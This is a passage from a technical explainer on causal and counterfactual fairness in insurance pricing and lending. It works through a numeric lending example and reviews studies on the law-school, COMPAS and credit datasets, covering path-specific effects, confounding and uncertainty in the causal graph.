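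Huang and Shimao model the whole process, including demand, in *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026). They use two French car insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute, and find that fairness in prices conflicts with fairness in markups. Suppose women cost an insurer 400 on average and men 500, and the insurer charges 450 and 550, earning 50 from each customer. If a regulator requires a single price of 500, the insurer earns 100 from each woman and nothing from each man.

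Slides published by the Actuaries Institute (2024) give earlier results from the same project. The researchers took 100,000 French liability policies from 2009 and 2010, simulated customers using demand models from other studies, and calculated the most profitable price for each customer. Women had lower prices than men on average but higher markups. Applying fairness rules to the cost model narrowed the price gap and widened the markup gap. A likely reason is that the rules stop the insurer from passing on women's lower costs, so women's prices rise while the cost of insuring them stays the same.

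In these simulations, small losses of accuracy caused larger percentage losses of profit. According to the slides, a 0.5% drop in the cost model's accuracy could reduce both profit and consumer welfare by 5%. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports a somewhat smaller effect from a talk Huang gave in June 2026. There, a drop of less than 1% cut profit by between 3% and just over 4%. Some consumers gained and others lost, even when the average effect looked small.

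Regulators could instead ban price optimization, the practice of setting prices based on how likely customers are to leave. In the simulations, a ban made both customers and the insurer worse off when there was only one insurer, but under competition it could benefit both women and men. Huang and Shimao likewise report that the effect of a ban depends on the market.

These results don't show that averaging fails at what it was designed to do, since Lindholm and colleagues said in 2022 that they were not addressing the market effects of banning a characteristic from pricing. But an insurer that averages gender out of its cost model and then predicts loyalty from the same features may reintroduce gender through the markup.

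One of the four, Mario Wüthrich, has since helped develop a framework for evaluating the premiums charged as well as the risk estimates behind them. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study insurers that sort customers into price classes and then shift some of the cost between classes. They prove that if everyone pays exactly the price of their own risk, there is a limit to how similar the classes can be in their mix of protected groups. Shifting costs between classes can change what each group pays on average, but may move individual premiums further from the risks they are meant to cover.

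## Blocking chosen paths from the protected attribute

A lender who averages group membership out of its predictions still uses savings as it finds them. If one group has smaller savings because of its group, its members get lower predictions. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a stricter standard. A predictor is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have had the same distribution had their protected attribute been different:

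Pr(R_{A←a} = r | X = x, A = a) = Pr(R_{A←a′} = r | X = x, A = a)

This must hold for every prediction r and every other value a′. X stands for all the observed features, and R_{A←a′} is the prediction the person would have received with A = a′. Both sides condition on the same values because both describe someone who has features x and actually belongs to group a.

### Infer, change, recompute

Working out what would have happened to one person takes three steps. The applicant from the first section has A = 1, a neighbourhood score of 1.4 and savings of 1.5.

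1. **Infer the noise terms.** From P = A + N_P, the lender finds N_P = 0.4. From X = A + 0.5P + N_X, it finds N_X = 1.5 − 1 − 0.7 = −0.2.
2. **Change A.** Set A to 0 and keep both noise terms, which stand for everything about the applicant that doesn't come from their group.
3. **Recompute.** The neighbourhood score becomes 0.4, and savings become 0 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

The predictor R = X gives 1.5 for the actual applicant and 0 for the counterfactual one, so it isn't counterfactually fair. The most accurate predictor that is fair in this sense uses only the noise terms:

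R = 0.5N_P + N_X = X − 1.5A

It predicts 0 for this applicant in either group.

Two people with the same savings can get very different predictions from this formula. If both have savings of 1.5, the one with A = 1 gets 0 and the one with A = −1 gets 3. Kusner and colleagues explain that this is consistent with their definition because people from different groups who share the same features must differ in their noise terms. Comparing them therefore doesn't show what would have happened to either one had they belonged to the other group.

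The formula also needs A as an input, which US lending rules forbid when A is race. If the lender has only P and X, it has to use a multiple of X − 1.5P, the combination that satisfied demographic parity earlier. Even the best multiple accounts for less than 4% of the variance in savings.

A weaker rule would require only that R have the same distribution under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). Kusner and colleagues reject it because opposite effects on different people can cancel out, which is also why Salimi and colleagues object to interventions on the proxy.

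### How much of the causal model is needed

Any function of variables that A doesn't affect is counterfactually fair, since changing A doesn't change those variables. A modeller who uses only such variables needs to know only which features A affects, but Kusner and colleagues expect few observed features to qualify when A is something like race. Their second option is to assume that a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, influences the observed features and is independent of A, and to estimate that variable for each person. The third option, used in the lending example, is to write a full set of equations and calculate each person's noise terms from them. Each option assumes more than the last and lets the predictor use more information.

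Ordinary regression is sometimes enough if it includes the protected attribute. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than others. Suppose the preference for red cars is X = A + aggressiveness, where A represents race, and accidents equal aggressiveness. Suppose also that A and aggressiveness are independent with variance 1. An insurer that leaves out race gives X a weight of 0.5, so its average price rises by 0.5 for each unit of A. If it includes race, its prediction is X − A, which equals aggressiveness.

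This doesn't work for the lender, because group membership affects savings and, through savings, repayment, and a regression on A, P and X returns R = X.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam score (LSAT) and earlier grade-point average. They assumed that race and sex affect all three, which ruled out using the observed scores directly. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest.

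| Model | What it uses | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | the parts of LSAT and earlier grades that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | an estimate of the student's knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add applies the lending formula in another setting. It predicts each score from race and sex, subtracts that prediction from the actual score, and uses the difference. Its error is about 5% higher than the full model's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher than the full model's.

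Kusner and colleagues tested the two ordinary models for fairness by treating the causal model behind Fair K as true and using it to generate versions of students with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because sex had little effect on either score in the fitted causal model. The unaware model behaved similarly but was closer to fair. Because the test assumes the causal model is correct, it can't show whether Fair K is fair to real students.

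### Fair ranges

A school might want a range of likely grades instead of a single number. Conformal prediction produces this range by measuring a model's errors on students it wasn't trained on and making the range wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those errors. If changing a student's race would change the prediction, it would also move the range.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) corrects the range without retraining the model. For each possible grade, the method calculates how wrong the model would be for the actual student and for the same student with a different race and recomputed scores. It combines the two errors, for example by averaging them, and keeps the grades whose combined error is small enough. The student and their counterfactual version have the same two errors, so they get the same range.

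On the law-school data, ordinary conformal ranges were 2.85 long on average. About 40% of the values covered by a student's actual and counterfactual ranges fell in only one of them. The new method reduced that share to zero with ranges 3.11 long, which still contained the true grade 90% of the time. Joining the two ordinary ranges also reduced it to zero, but produced ranges 3.57 long.

Guldogan and colleagues also compared their method with models retrained to be counterfactually fair. One of these, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), averages a person's predictions across groups with fixed weights, like the discrimination-free price, but it also recomputes the person's features for each group. In the lending example this gives X − 1.5A. On the law-school data, the retrained models produced slightly shorter ranges (about 2.96), but their mean squared error was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the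 original model.

Guldogan and colleagues do not alter the original model's point predictions, so the model stays accurate. But those predictions still shift by 0.72 on average when race changes, so the fairer ranges would not help a school that ranks applicants by predicted grade.

The method also depends on good counterfactuals. In a second test, a model predicted which of 28 professions a biography described, with gender as the protected attribute. The disparity between actual and counterfactual sets of professions fell from 0.20 to zero. When Guldogan and colleagues added noise to the counterfactuals, the disparity fell only to 0.11.

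### Removing some paths and keeping others

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the protected attribute, including effects that many people accept. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in the Berkeley graph without confounding, a counterfactually fair admissions process must satisfy demographic parity. The university would therefore fail this criterion even if every department treated men and women identically. Anyone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable needs a criterion that applies to only some paths.

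Path-specific effects provide one. They use nested counterfactuals, in which one hypothetical value appears inside another. In the lending example,

X(a, P(a′))

is what a person's savings would be if their group were a, but their neighbourhood score were what it would have been had their group been a′. Nobody could ever observe this combination, since it gives one person two groups at once. The equations still give it a value:

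X(a, P(a′)) = a + 0.5(a′ + N_P) + N_X

Raising a by one unit while a′ stays fixed adds 1 to savings, which is the effect along A → X. Raising a′ by one unit while a stays fixed adds 0.5, which is the effect along A → P → X.

To block only the path through neighbourhood, the lender keeps each person's real group in the first position and puts a baseline value, such as the average of 0, in the second:

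R = X(A, P(0)) = A + 0.5N_P + N_X = X − 0.5A

For the applicant above, this gives 1. Choosing a different baseline would raise or lower every prediction by the same amount.

### Three places to make the correction

The early path-specific methods intervene at different stages. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) repair the data before training. A lender could do this by subtracting 0.5A from each past borrower's recorded repayment. A model trained on the repaired records with A, P and X as inputs would learn X − 0.5A.

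If the lender trains on the corrected data but leaves A out of the inputs, however, the repair only partly works. The model has to estimate A from the neighbourhood score and savings, and the best linear estimate is (X + 0.5P)/3. Its prediction is then 5X/6 − P/12, so A still has an effect of 1/3 through neighbourhood, two-thirds of the original 0.5.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) make the correction while fitting the model. They choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable, among those that keep the forbidden path-specific effect close to zero. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, note that this method assumes linear equations. The method of Zhang, Wu and Wu doesn't need that assumption, but it handles only effects that the graph and the data determine uniquely.

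Constraining one path can shift the effect onto another. If the lender requires only that the combined effect through neighbourhood be zero, the most accurate predictor is the earlier one, X − 0.5P + 0.5A, which makes up for the lost effect by using A directly. To prevent this, the lender would also have to restrict the direct path.

Chiappa (2019) makes the correction at prediction time. The method infers a new applicant's noise terms, recalculates the variables along the unfair paths with A set to a baseline value, and predicts from the corrected values. The applicant's neighbourhood score becomes 0.4 and their savings become 1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1, so a model that predicts repayment from savings gives 1. The lender must know each new applicant's group to do this.

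### The predictors compared

The table compares these predictors with the one that intervenes on neighbourhood. The last column gives each predictor's prediction for the applicant with A = 1, a neighbourhood score of 1.4 and savings of 1.5.

| Predictor | What the lender removes | What remains | Effect of do(P) | Average gap by A | Variance accounted for | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
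| X | nothing | 1.5A + 0.5N_P + N_X | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |
| X − 0.5A | A → P → X | A + 0.5N_P + N_X | 0.5 | 1 | 93% | 1 |
| X − 0.5P | all effects of P | A + N_X | 0 | 1 | 86% | 0.8 |
| X − A | A → X | 0.5A + 0.5N_P + N_X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 0.5 |
| X − 1.5A | all effects of A | 0.5N_P + N_X | 0.5 | 0 | 36% | 0 |

X − 0.5A and X − 0.5P leave the same average gap, but they differ by 0.5N_P, the effect of the part of the neighbourhood score unrelated to group. The applicant lives in a slightly better area than expected from their group alone, which added 0.2 to their savings. Only X − 0.5A keeps this advantage in the prediction.

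The choice between them depends on what is considered unfair. If the problem is that segregated housing has held back one group, X − 0.5A corrects for that and leaves other differences between neighbourhoods alone. If nobody's prospects should depend on where they live, the lender needs X − 0.5P, which also corrects for address when a person's group had no influence on where they live.

The fourth column shows that counterfactual fairness doesn't prevent proxy discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it. Under X − 1.5A, forcing everyone's neighbourhood score up by one unit still raises predictions by 0.5. Conversely, X − 0.5P has no proxy discrimination but isn't counterfactually fair, since changing an applicant's group would change their prediction.

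### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Nested counterfactuals can also explain an existing disparity. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) use them to split the difference between two groups into three parts. For savings, with neighbourhood as the mediator, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Comparison | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | X(1, P(0)) − X(0, P(0)) | 1 |
| Indirect | X(0, P(1)) − X(0, P(0)) | 0.5 |
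| Spurious | what X would be at A = 0, for people with A = 1 compared with people with A = 0 | 0 |

Rho and colleagues give the general versions, which compare probabilities instead of averages and take the direct and indirect parts within a chosen group.

The spurious part is zero here because nothing in the graph affects A. Suppose people's birthplace influences both their group and their savings, and adds 0.3 to the savings gap. The observed gap is then 1.8, but changing someone's group would remove only 1.5, because their birthplace would stay the same. Counterfactual fairness also leaves the 0.3 in place. Kusner and colleagues reply that if this seems wrong, the list of protected attributes is too short. If race is protected, for example, they think the mother's race should be protected too.

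The direct and indirect parts don't always add up to the whole effect. If the equation for savings also contained the term 0.2 × A × P, moving from A = 0 to A = 1 would raise average savings by 1.7, while the direct and indirect parts in the table would still be 1 and 0.5. The missing 0.2 appears only when group and neighbourhood change together. If we instead measure the indirect part for someone who already has A = 1, it is 0.7, and the two parts add up to 1.7.

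Rho and colleagues applied the split to COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. They found a positive spurious effect on the score for African-American defendants compared with everyone else, and a negative direct effect of being older. The spurious effect is the part of the racial difference that comes from common causes of race and the score, which in their graph might include birthplace.

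Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) turned the three parts into requirements for a predictor. Edström and colleagues based their two rules on these requirements. The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction along forbidden paths, and along allowed paths it must affect the prediction as it affects the real outcome.

### Measuring the effects of blocking

Edström and colleagues also show when a predictor can satisfy both rules. Suppose the direct effect of age on reoffending is forbidden but the effect of prior offences is allowed. A predictor can then satisfy both rules only if each additional prior offence raises the expected outcome by the same amount at every age. Otherwise, it can't reproduce the effect of prior offences without using age.

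They tested their tuning method on COMPAS data for African-American and Caucasian defendants. They forbade the direct effects of race, sex and age but allowed effects through prior offences and the degree of the charge. In the table, "forbidden effect" is the size of the direct effects that remain, and "distortion" is how far the allowed effects moved from those in the unconstrained model.

| Model | Accuracy | Forbidden effect | Distortion |
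|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Tuned, equal weight on both aims | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Tuned, more weight on removing direct effects | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on direct effects only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes set to typical values | 63% | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The last row is a simplified version of Lindholm and colleagues' method that uses one typical value instead of averaging over all values. The four constrained models differ little in accuracy, and their confidence intervals overlap, but the distortion varies much more.

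Some of the distortion arises because the network starts using allowed features as proxies for the protected attribute. In a simulation, the outcome depended on the protected attribute with a weight of −1 and on two allowed features with weights of 1 each. Both features were correlated with the protected attribute. When Edström and colleagues penalized only the direct effect of the protected attribute, the network's weights on the allowed features fell to about 0.5.

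Derivatives are less reliable for measuring the effect of yes/no attributes. In the model with equal weight on both aims, the derivative measure of sex's remaining effect was 0.01, but switching the recorded sex changed the model's raw score by 0.11. The two can differ because a curve can be flat at both values of the attribute and still rise between them. Edström and colleagues recommend penalizing the change in score caused by the switch when that is the effect of interest.

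Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose a path-specific measure for auditors: the share of applicants whose decision would flip if their protected attribute changed along forbidden paths only. They generated 10,000 synthetic credit applicants and varied how gender affected the outcome. When gender acted only through debt and credit score, which the lender had declared acceptable, the path-specific measure was zero. The measure for full counterfactual fairness was 0.06, just over the audit's limit of 0.05. When they added direct discrimination, the path-specific measure rose to 0.43.

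Another of their scenarios, meant to represent proxy discrimination, penalizes applicants over 55. But in the published equations age doesn't depend on gender, so it is unclear how age could act as a proxy for gender. The measure was nevertheless 0.39.

On the German Credit dataset of 1,000 people, Kareem and Çeliktaş report that 20% of decisions would flip through the direct effect of sex, while approval rates for men and women differed by only about 9 percentage points. They conclude that the ordinary measure, the difference in approval rates, understates the harm. But the two figures measure different things. If some women would gain from being treated as men and others would lose, both kinds of flip add to the 20% but offset each other in the difference in approval rates.

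### Is it only demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler criterion. They first show that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The hidden variables behind such a predictor, for example X − 1.5A, are independent of group membership, so its predictions must be too.

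Their second result goes in the other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its output is independent of the group, as a hidden variable should be, so they declare that output to be the hidden variable. A new predictor that repeats this variable doesn't change when the group changes, so it is counterfactually fair under the causal model they invented.

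Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first result in the basic case, where nothing confounds the protected attribute and every path from it is forbidden. Silva, who co-wrote the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, rejects the second, arguing that a number calculated from the data doesn't become a cause of the data by being called a hidden variable, and that the causal model has to come from knowledge of the subject.

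Silva's counterexample uses two groups whose scores follow normal distributions. The predictor is the number of standard deviations each person is above or below their own group's average. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on how strongly a person's score in one group is correlated with the score they would have had in the other. Someone one standard deviation above their group's average would also be one standard deviation above the other group's average if the correlation is 1, but only half a standard deviation above it, on average, if the correlation is 0.5. Even an experiment can't measure this correlation, because nobody belongs to both groups.

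The problem does not appear in the lending example because the example assumes that each person would have the same N_P and N_X in either group. Under that assumption, X − 1.5A is counterfactually fair. If a person's noise terms would have been different in the other group, the same formula would still satisfy demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness, and the lender's data would look the same.

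Rosenblatt and Witter's result applies when the modeller is free to choose the causal model. They don't dispute that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can fail under a causal model that someone else has fixed. Letting the modeller choose is worrying in practice because a company could invent a causal model to fit a predictor it already has.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law-school data and two other datasets, from healthcare and lending. Two simple methods for demographic parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness. One of the simple methods rescales predictions so that every group has the same average and spread. In the lending example, this gives a multiple of X − 1.5A without any causal graph. Silva objects that one of the three comparisons was misconceived. The first option, as originally defined,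 uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but Rosenblatt and Witter implemented it by only deleting the protected attribute.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a student's underlying ability is independent of their group and can be worked out from their features and group. When a student's group changes, their ability stays the same, but other influences, such as a distracting neighbour, are drawn afresh. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability. The method ranks each student among members of the same group with the same ability, and gives them the average prediction for that rank across groups.

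On the law-school data, this left 0.9% of the original model's counterfactual unfairness, while a method that enforces demographic parity left 8.8%. Both methods raised the error by about 5%. The results changed when Generali Lince and colleagues estimated ability with a neural network instead. Their method then left 20% of the unfairness, and enforcing demographic parity made it more than 16 times worse. A model that satisfies demographic parity can therefore be far from counterfactually fair to students, and how far depends on an estimate of ability that nobody can check directly.

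### Policies that everyone would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* that when a decision policy satisfies causal fairness criteria, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone with preferences in a broad class would prefer. In college admissions, this class includes everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity. One prominent criterion would require a college to admit all applicants with the same probability, regardless of their qualifications.

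The lending example shows how this can happen. Suppose the noise terms are normally distributed and the lender approves everyone whose X − 0.5P is above some cut-off. Within each group, this ranks people by N_X and ignores the rest of what determines their savings. The lender could instead approve the same number of people from each group but choose those with the highest savings. The gap between approved borrowers' average savings and their group's average would then be about 12% larger. Anyone who cares only about repayment and how many loans each group gets would prefer the second policy.

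X − 0.5A and X − 1.5A avoid this loss, since both rank people within each group by savings. This holds only because group membership shifts everyone's savings by the same amount. If membership affected some people more than others, correcting for it could change the order within a group as well.

The argument assumes that people judge a policy by its results. An applicant who has saved less because their neighbourhood is poor may think it unfair for the lender to count this against them, and so may not prefer the second policy, even if it produces more repayment and just as many loans to their group.

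Supporters of causal criteria also question whether the recorded outcome is worth predicting accurately. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that decides where to send police by predicting arrests. Some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police, so an accurate model would send even more officers there. Edström and colleagues call some loss of accuracy "expected and even desirable" when the data reflect a biased process. This argument is weaker for lending, because repayment is what the lender needs to predict, whereas arrests are a poor measure of crime. A loan that someone can't repay may also leave them worse off, whatever the reason for their low savings.

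## What happens when the causal graph is wrong or disputed

In the lending example, every correction worked because the graph was correct by construction. A real lender has to draw the graph from incomplete knowledge and may leave out a cause or point an arrow the wrong way.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose some applicants get money from their parents, which helps them live in better areas and also adds to their savings. The lender has no record of this money. Call it H, with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume it is unrelated to group membership:

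- P = A + H + N_P
- X = A + 0.5P + H + N_X

The true effect of neighbourhood on savings, β, is still 0.5. The lender estimates it as before, by regressing savings on the neighbourhood score and group. Among people in the same group, the score varies only through H + N_P, and part of that variation now comes with extra savings:

estimated β = 0.5 + Cov(H, H + N_P) / Var(H + N_P) = 0.5 + 1/2 = 1

The lender therefore subtracts the whole neighbourhood score and predicts R = λ_X(X − P). Under do(P = p), this becomes

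λ_X(A + 0.5p + H + N_X − p) = λ_X(A + H + N_X) − 0.5λ_X p

The remaining proxy effect is λ_X × (true β − estimated β). With λ_X = 1, it is −0.5, as large as the effect the lender set out to remove but in the opposite direction. Refitting the model for accuracy raises λ_X to about 1.29 and changes the remaining effect to −0.64. This error doesn't show up in the lender's records, because X − P is uncorrelated with P within each group.

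A hidden cause can also mask the effect. If H were a willingness to spend heavily on housing, it might raise the neighbourhood score by 1 and lower savings by 1. The estimated β would then be 0, and the lender would remove none of the neighbourhood effect.

Parental money doesn't damage all the methods equally.

| Aim | Correct predictor | What the lender would use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all effects of P | X − 0.5P | X − P | Effect of do(P) is −0.5 |
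| Block only A → P → X | X − 0.5A | X − A | Half of A → X disappears too |
| Remove all effects of A | X − 1.5A | X − 1.5A | Correct |

Counterfactual fairness still works here because H is unrelated to A. A simple regression of savings on group gives the total effect, 1.5, and the lender doesn't need to know how much of it goes through neighbourhood. The other two methods depend on that share.

### Sensitivity analysis

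The lender can't measure H, but it can work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change its conclusions. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the original lending data, the regression gives β = 0.5. If a hidden cause makes the noise in P and the noise in X correlated, with correlation ρ, the same data imply a different true effect:

β = 0.5 − ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

If the correlation ρ is between −0.2 and 0.2, β could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the predictor X − 0.5P might keep a proxy effect of up to 0.2 in either direction. At ρ = 0.45, β is about zero, so neighbourhood has little or no effect on savings. The data fit every value of ρ equally well, so someone who knows about housing and savings has to judge which values are plausible.

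Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) developed this kind of analysis for counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They fit a causal model that assumes no hidden confounding and train a fair predictor on its noise terms. They then fit a second model with the same arrows but correlated noise, and use it to generate a counterfactual version of each person. If the first model were right, each person and their counterfactual would get the same prediction. The average squared difference between the two predictions measures how unfair the predictor would be if the second model were true. With more than two features, many patterns of correlation are possible, so an algorithm searches for the one that produces the most unfairness within a chosen limit.

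Kilbertus and colleagues tested the method on the law-school data, with race as the protected attribute and hidden confounding between earlier grades and the LSAT score. Unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then grew only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9. They suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the first jump. At every correlation, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than ordinary models, whether or not those models used race. The comparison is rough because they scored the ordinary models by how far those models' predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by comparing people with their counterfactuals.

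Their method covers hidden causes that link features to one another. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, consider hidden causes that link the protected attribute itself to the outcome, to a mediator or to an observed confounder. The user chooses a number, Γ, that limits how much more or less common a hidden background can be in one group than it would be if group membership were random. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. For any larger value, Schröder and colleagues derive the highest and lowest direct, indirect and spurious effects that the data allow. They then train a neural network so that the worst of these stays below a chosen threshold.

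In one test on synthetic data, the direct effect in an ordinary model was between 0.06 and 0.14. A fair model that ignored hidden confounding reduced it only to about 0.05, while the robust model reduced it to between 0.00 and 0.01. Schröder and colleagues also used a US survey of inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both. The guarantee holds only if Γ is at least as large as the real confounding, which can't be determined from the data.

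A missing arrow can distort an audit more than a hidden confounder. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested both on synthetic credit applicants in a scenario with direct gender discrimination. With the correct graph, 43% of decisions would flip along forbidden paths. When they added a hidden confounder at the strongest setting, the lower end of the estimate fell to about 21%, still far above the audit's 5% limit. When they deleted the arrow from gender to the outcome, the estimate fell to 1.2% and the lender passed. Adding a false arrow raised it to 44.5%. In their scheme, the lender publishes the graph for its own audit, so the lender has an incentive to leave arrows out.

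### Several graphs that fit the data

Algorithms that search for a causal graph in data usually find a set of graphs rather than a single one. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent once B is known, and none implies any other independence. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests can't distinguish them. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that three widely used search algorithms often left some edges without a direction in the graphs they learned from the Adult income data.

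The lending graph implies no independences among A, P and X, so any ordering of the three variables gives an equivalent graph. Neighbourhood and savings can't affect group membership, which leaves two possible orderings, one with P → X and one with X → P.

The earlier section on observed data gave equations for the second graph that produce the same data. In that graph, X − 1.5A is still counterfactually fair, because group membership still changes savings by 1.5 in total. But X − 0.5P is no longer free of proxy discrimination, because forcing someone's neighbourhood score up by one unit lowers the prediction by 0.5 without changing their savings. If this graph is correct, a lender who subtracts the neighbourhood score creates a proxy effect that R = X didn't have.

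Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, prove a result that helps to explain this contrast. A variable is a descendant of A if a directed path leads to it from A. When the graph is only partly known, some variables are descendants of A in every equivalent graph, some in none and some in only certain graphs. If nothing in the graph affects A, the last category is empty, so a modeller can identify the features that A doesn't affect without knowing the full graph. A counterfactually fair model can safely use those features. To remove a proxy's effect, however, the lender also needs to know how the remaining features affect one another, which the result doesn't establish.

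The result doesn't help the lender much, because neighbourhood and savings are both descendants of A, and a model restricted to non-descendants would have no features left. In simulations with ten variables, where A could have causes, Zuo and colleagues found that using only features that definitely weren't descendants raised the prediction error from 0.62 to 1.14. The error would still have been 1.07 if the true graph were known, so the fairness rule accounted for most of the increase. Adding the uncertain features gave an error of 1.03 and an unfairness of 0.02, while a model that used every feature had an unfairness of 0.29.

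The loss of accuracy can be much smaller on real data. In a graph learned from the records of 395 students taking mathematics, sex affected only study time, going out, weekday drinking, and weekend drinking. Leaving out sex and these four features raised the error in predicting grades from 3.49 to 3.51. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the students in the data are not a selected group.

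Auditors can also ask how much a result changes from one plausible graph to another. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, propose the following procedure:

1. The auditor lists arrows that can't exist, such as any arrow from income to sex.
2. A search algorithm runs on many random resamples of the data under these restrictions.
3. The auditor collects every graph equivalent to one the algorithm found and fits linear equations to each.
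4. Each fitted graph generates a counterfactual for every person, and the auditor counts how many of the classifier's decisions switch.

The range of these counts shows how much the audit depends on the choice of graph. A separate score measures how much the graphs differ in their arrows. It is 0 if every arrow appears in all of them and 1 if every arrow appears in exactly half.

With no assumptions about the causal graph, an auditor using synthetic data with two features found that changing everyone from group 0 to group 1 switched an average of 21% of a simple classifier's negative decisions to positive, with a range of 0% to 60%. On the same data, requiring group membership to come before the features raised the average to 58%, with a range of 50% to 67%. Replacing that requirement with a ban on any arrow from the group to the first feature lowered the average to 0.4%, with a range of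 0% to 7%. A narrow range means only that the graphs still allowed give similar results, so a wrong assumption can make an auditor confident in the wrong answer.

Valério and colleagues then trained three classifiers on COMPAS records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex come before all other variables in the causal order. Changing white defendants' race to African-American switched between 27% and 42% of their "won't reoffend" predictions, depending on the classifier. The opposite change switched between 28% and 39% of African-American defendants' "will reoffend" predictions. For each classifier, these percentages varied by less than five percentage points across graphs. On the Adult data, an audit that had been inconclusive confidently found unfairness to women once the same kind of assumption was added.

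Other methods give some graphs more weight than others. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Singh et al., 2026) weights each candidate graph by how well it fits the data. This can rule out graphs that fit poorly, but it can't distinguish the lender's two graphs if the noise is normally distributed, because both then produce the same distribution of data.

### Effects that the data leave open

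Even a correct graph and unlimited data may leave a causal effect undetermined. Suppose an ideal experiment showed that a lender would approve 50% of applicants if all of them belonged to group A and 30% if all of them belonged to group B. The share of applicants whose decision depends on group membership could then be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 20% if everyone who would be approved as a member of B would also be approved as a member of A, and 80% if nobody would be approved in both cases. The experiment can't narrow this range, because nobody goes through it in both groups.

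Partial identification means reporting such a range instead of making further assumptions to get a single number. Rho and colleagues apply it to the direct, indirect and spurious effects described earlier. Their method searches for candidate graphs using an algorithm that allows hidden common causes, then removes any graphs that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it repeatedly draws hidden variables and equations that match the data and calculates the effect each time.

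Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of values for a hidden variable is enough to reproduce both the data and the effect, even if the variable could take infinitely many. If a set of hidden causes connects four yes/no variables that have no other causes in the graph, each hidden cause needs only 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values.

They ran the method on COMPAS risk scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table gives the middle 95% of the calculated effects on the chance of a high score, in percentage points.

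| Change | Part of the effect | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| To African-American | Spurious | 23 to 28 | 4 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | Direct | −24 to 0 | 24 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | Spurious | −26 to 32 | 58 |
| From female to male | Indirect | −6 to 17 | 23 |
| From female to male | Spurious | −13 to 15 | 28 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the width of the spurious effect for age as 42.) Most of these ranges are too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative. The range for the negative direct effect of age, one of the paper's main findings, just reaches zero.

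The range for race is narrow because the graph has no directed path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero, and the spurious effect must equal the whole observed gap of 25 points. For the same reason, COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. But Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect is still unfair when an algorithm produces the score, because the algorithm may be inferring something like a defendant's postcode.

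Besides auditing their own classifiers rather than the COMPAS score, Valério and colleagues interpret similar court records in the opposite way from Rho and colleagues. Valério and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, so once race is placed first in the causal order, its link with prior convictions has to be an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes, which account for the entire link in their graph. The number of defendants whose predictions depend on race is large under the first assumption and zero under the second, and neither study can test with these data which assumption is right.

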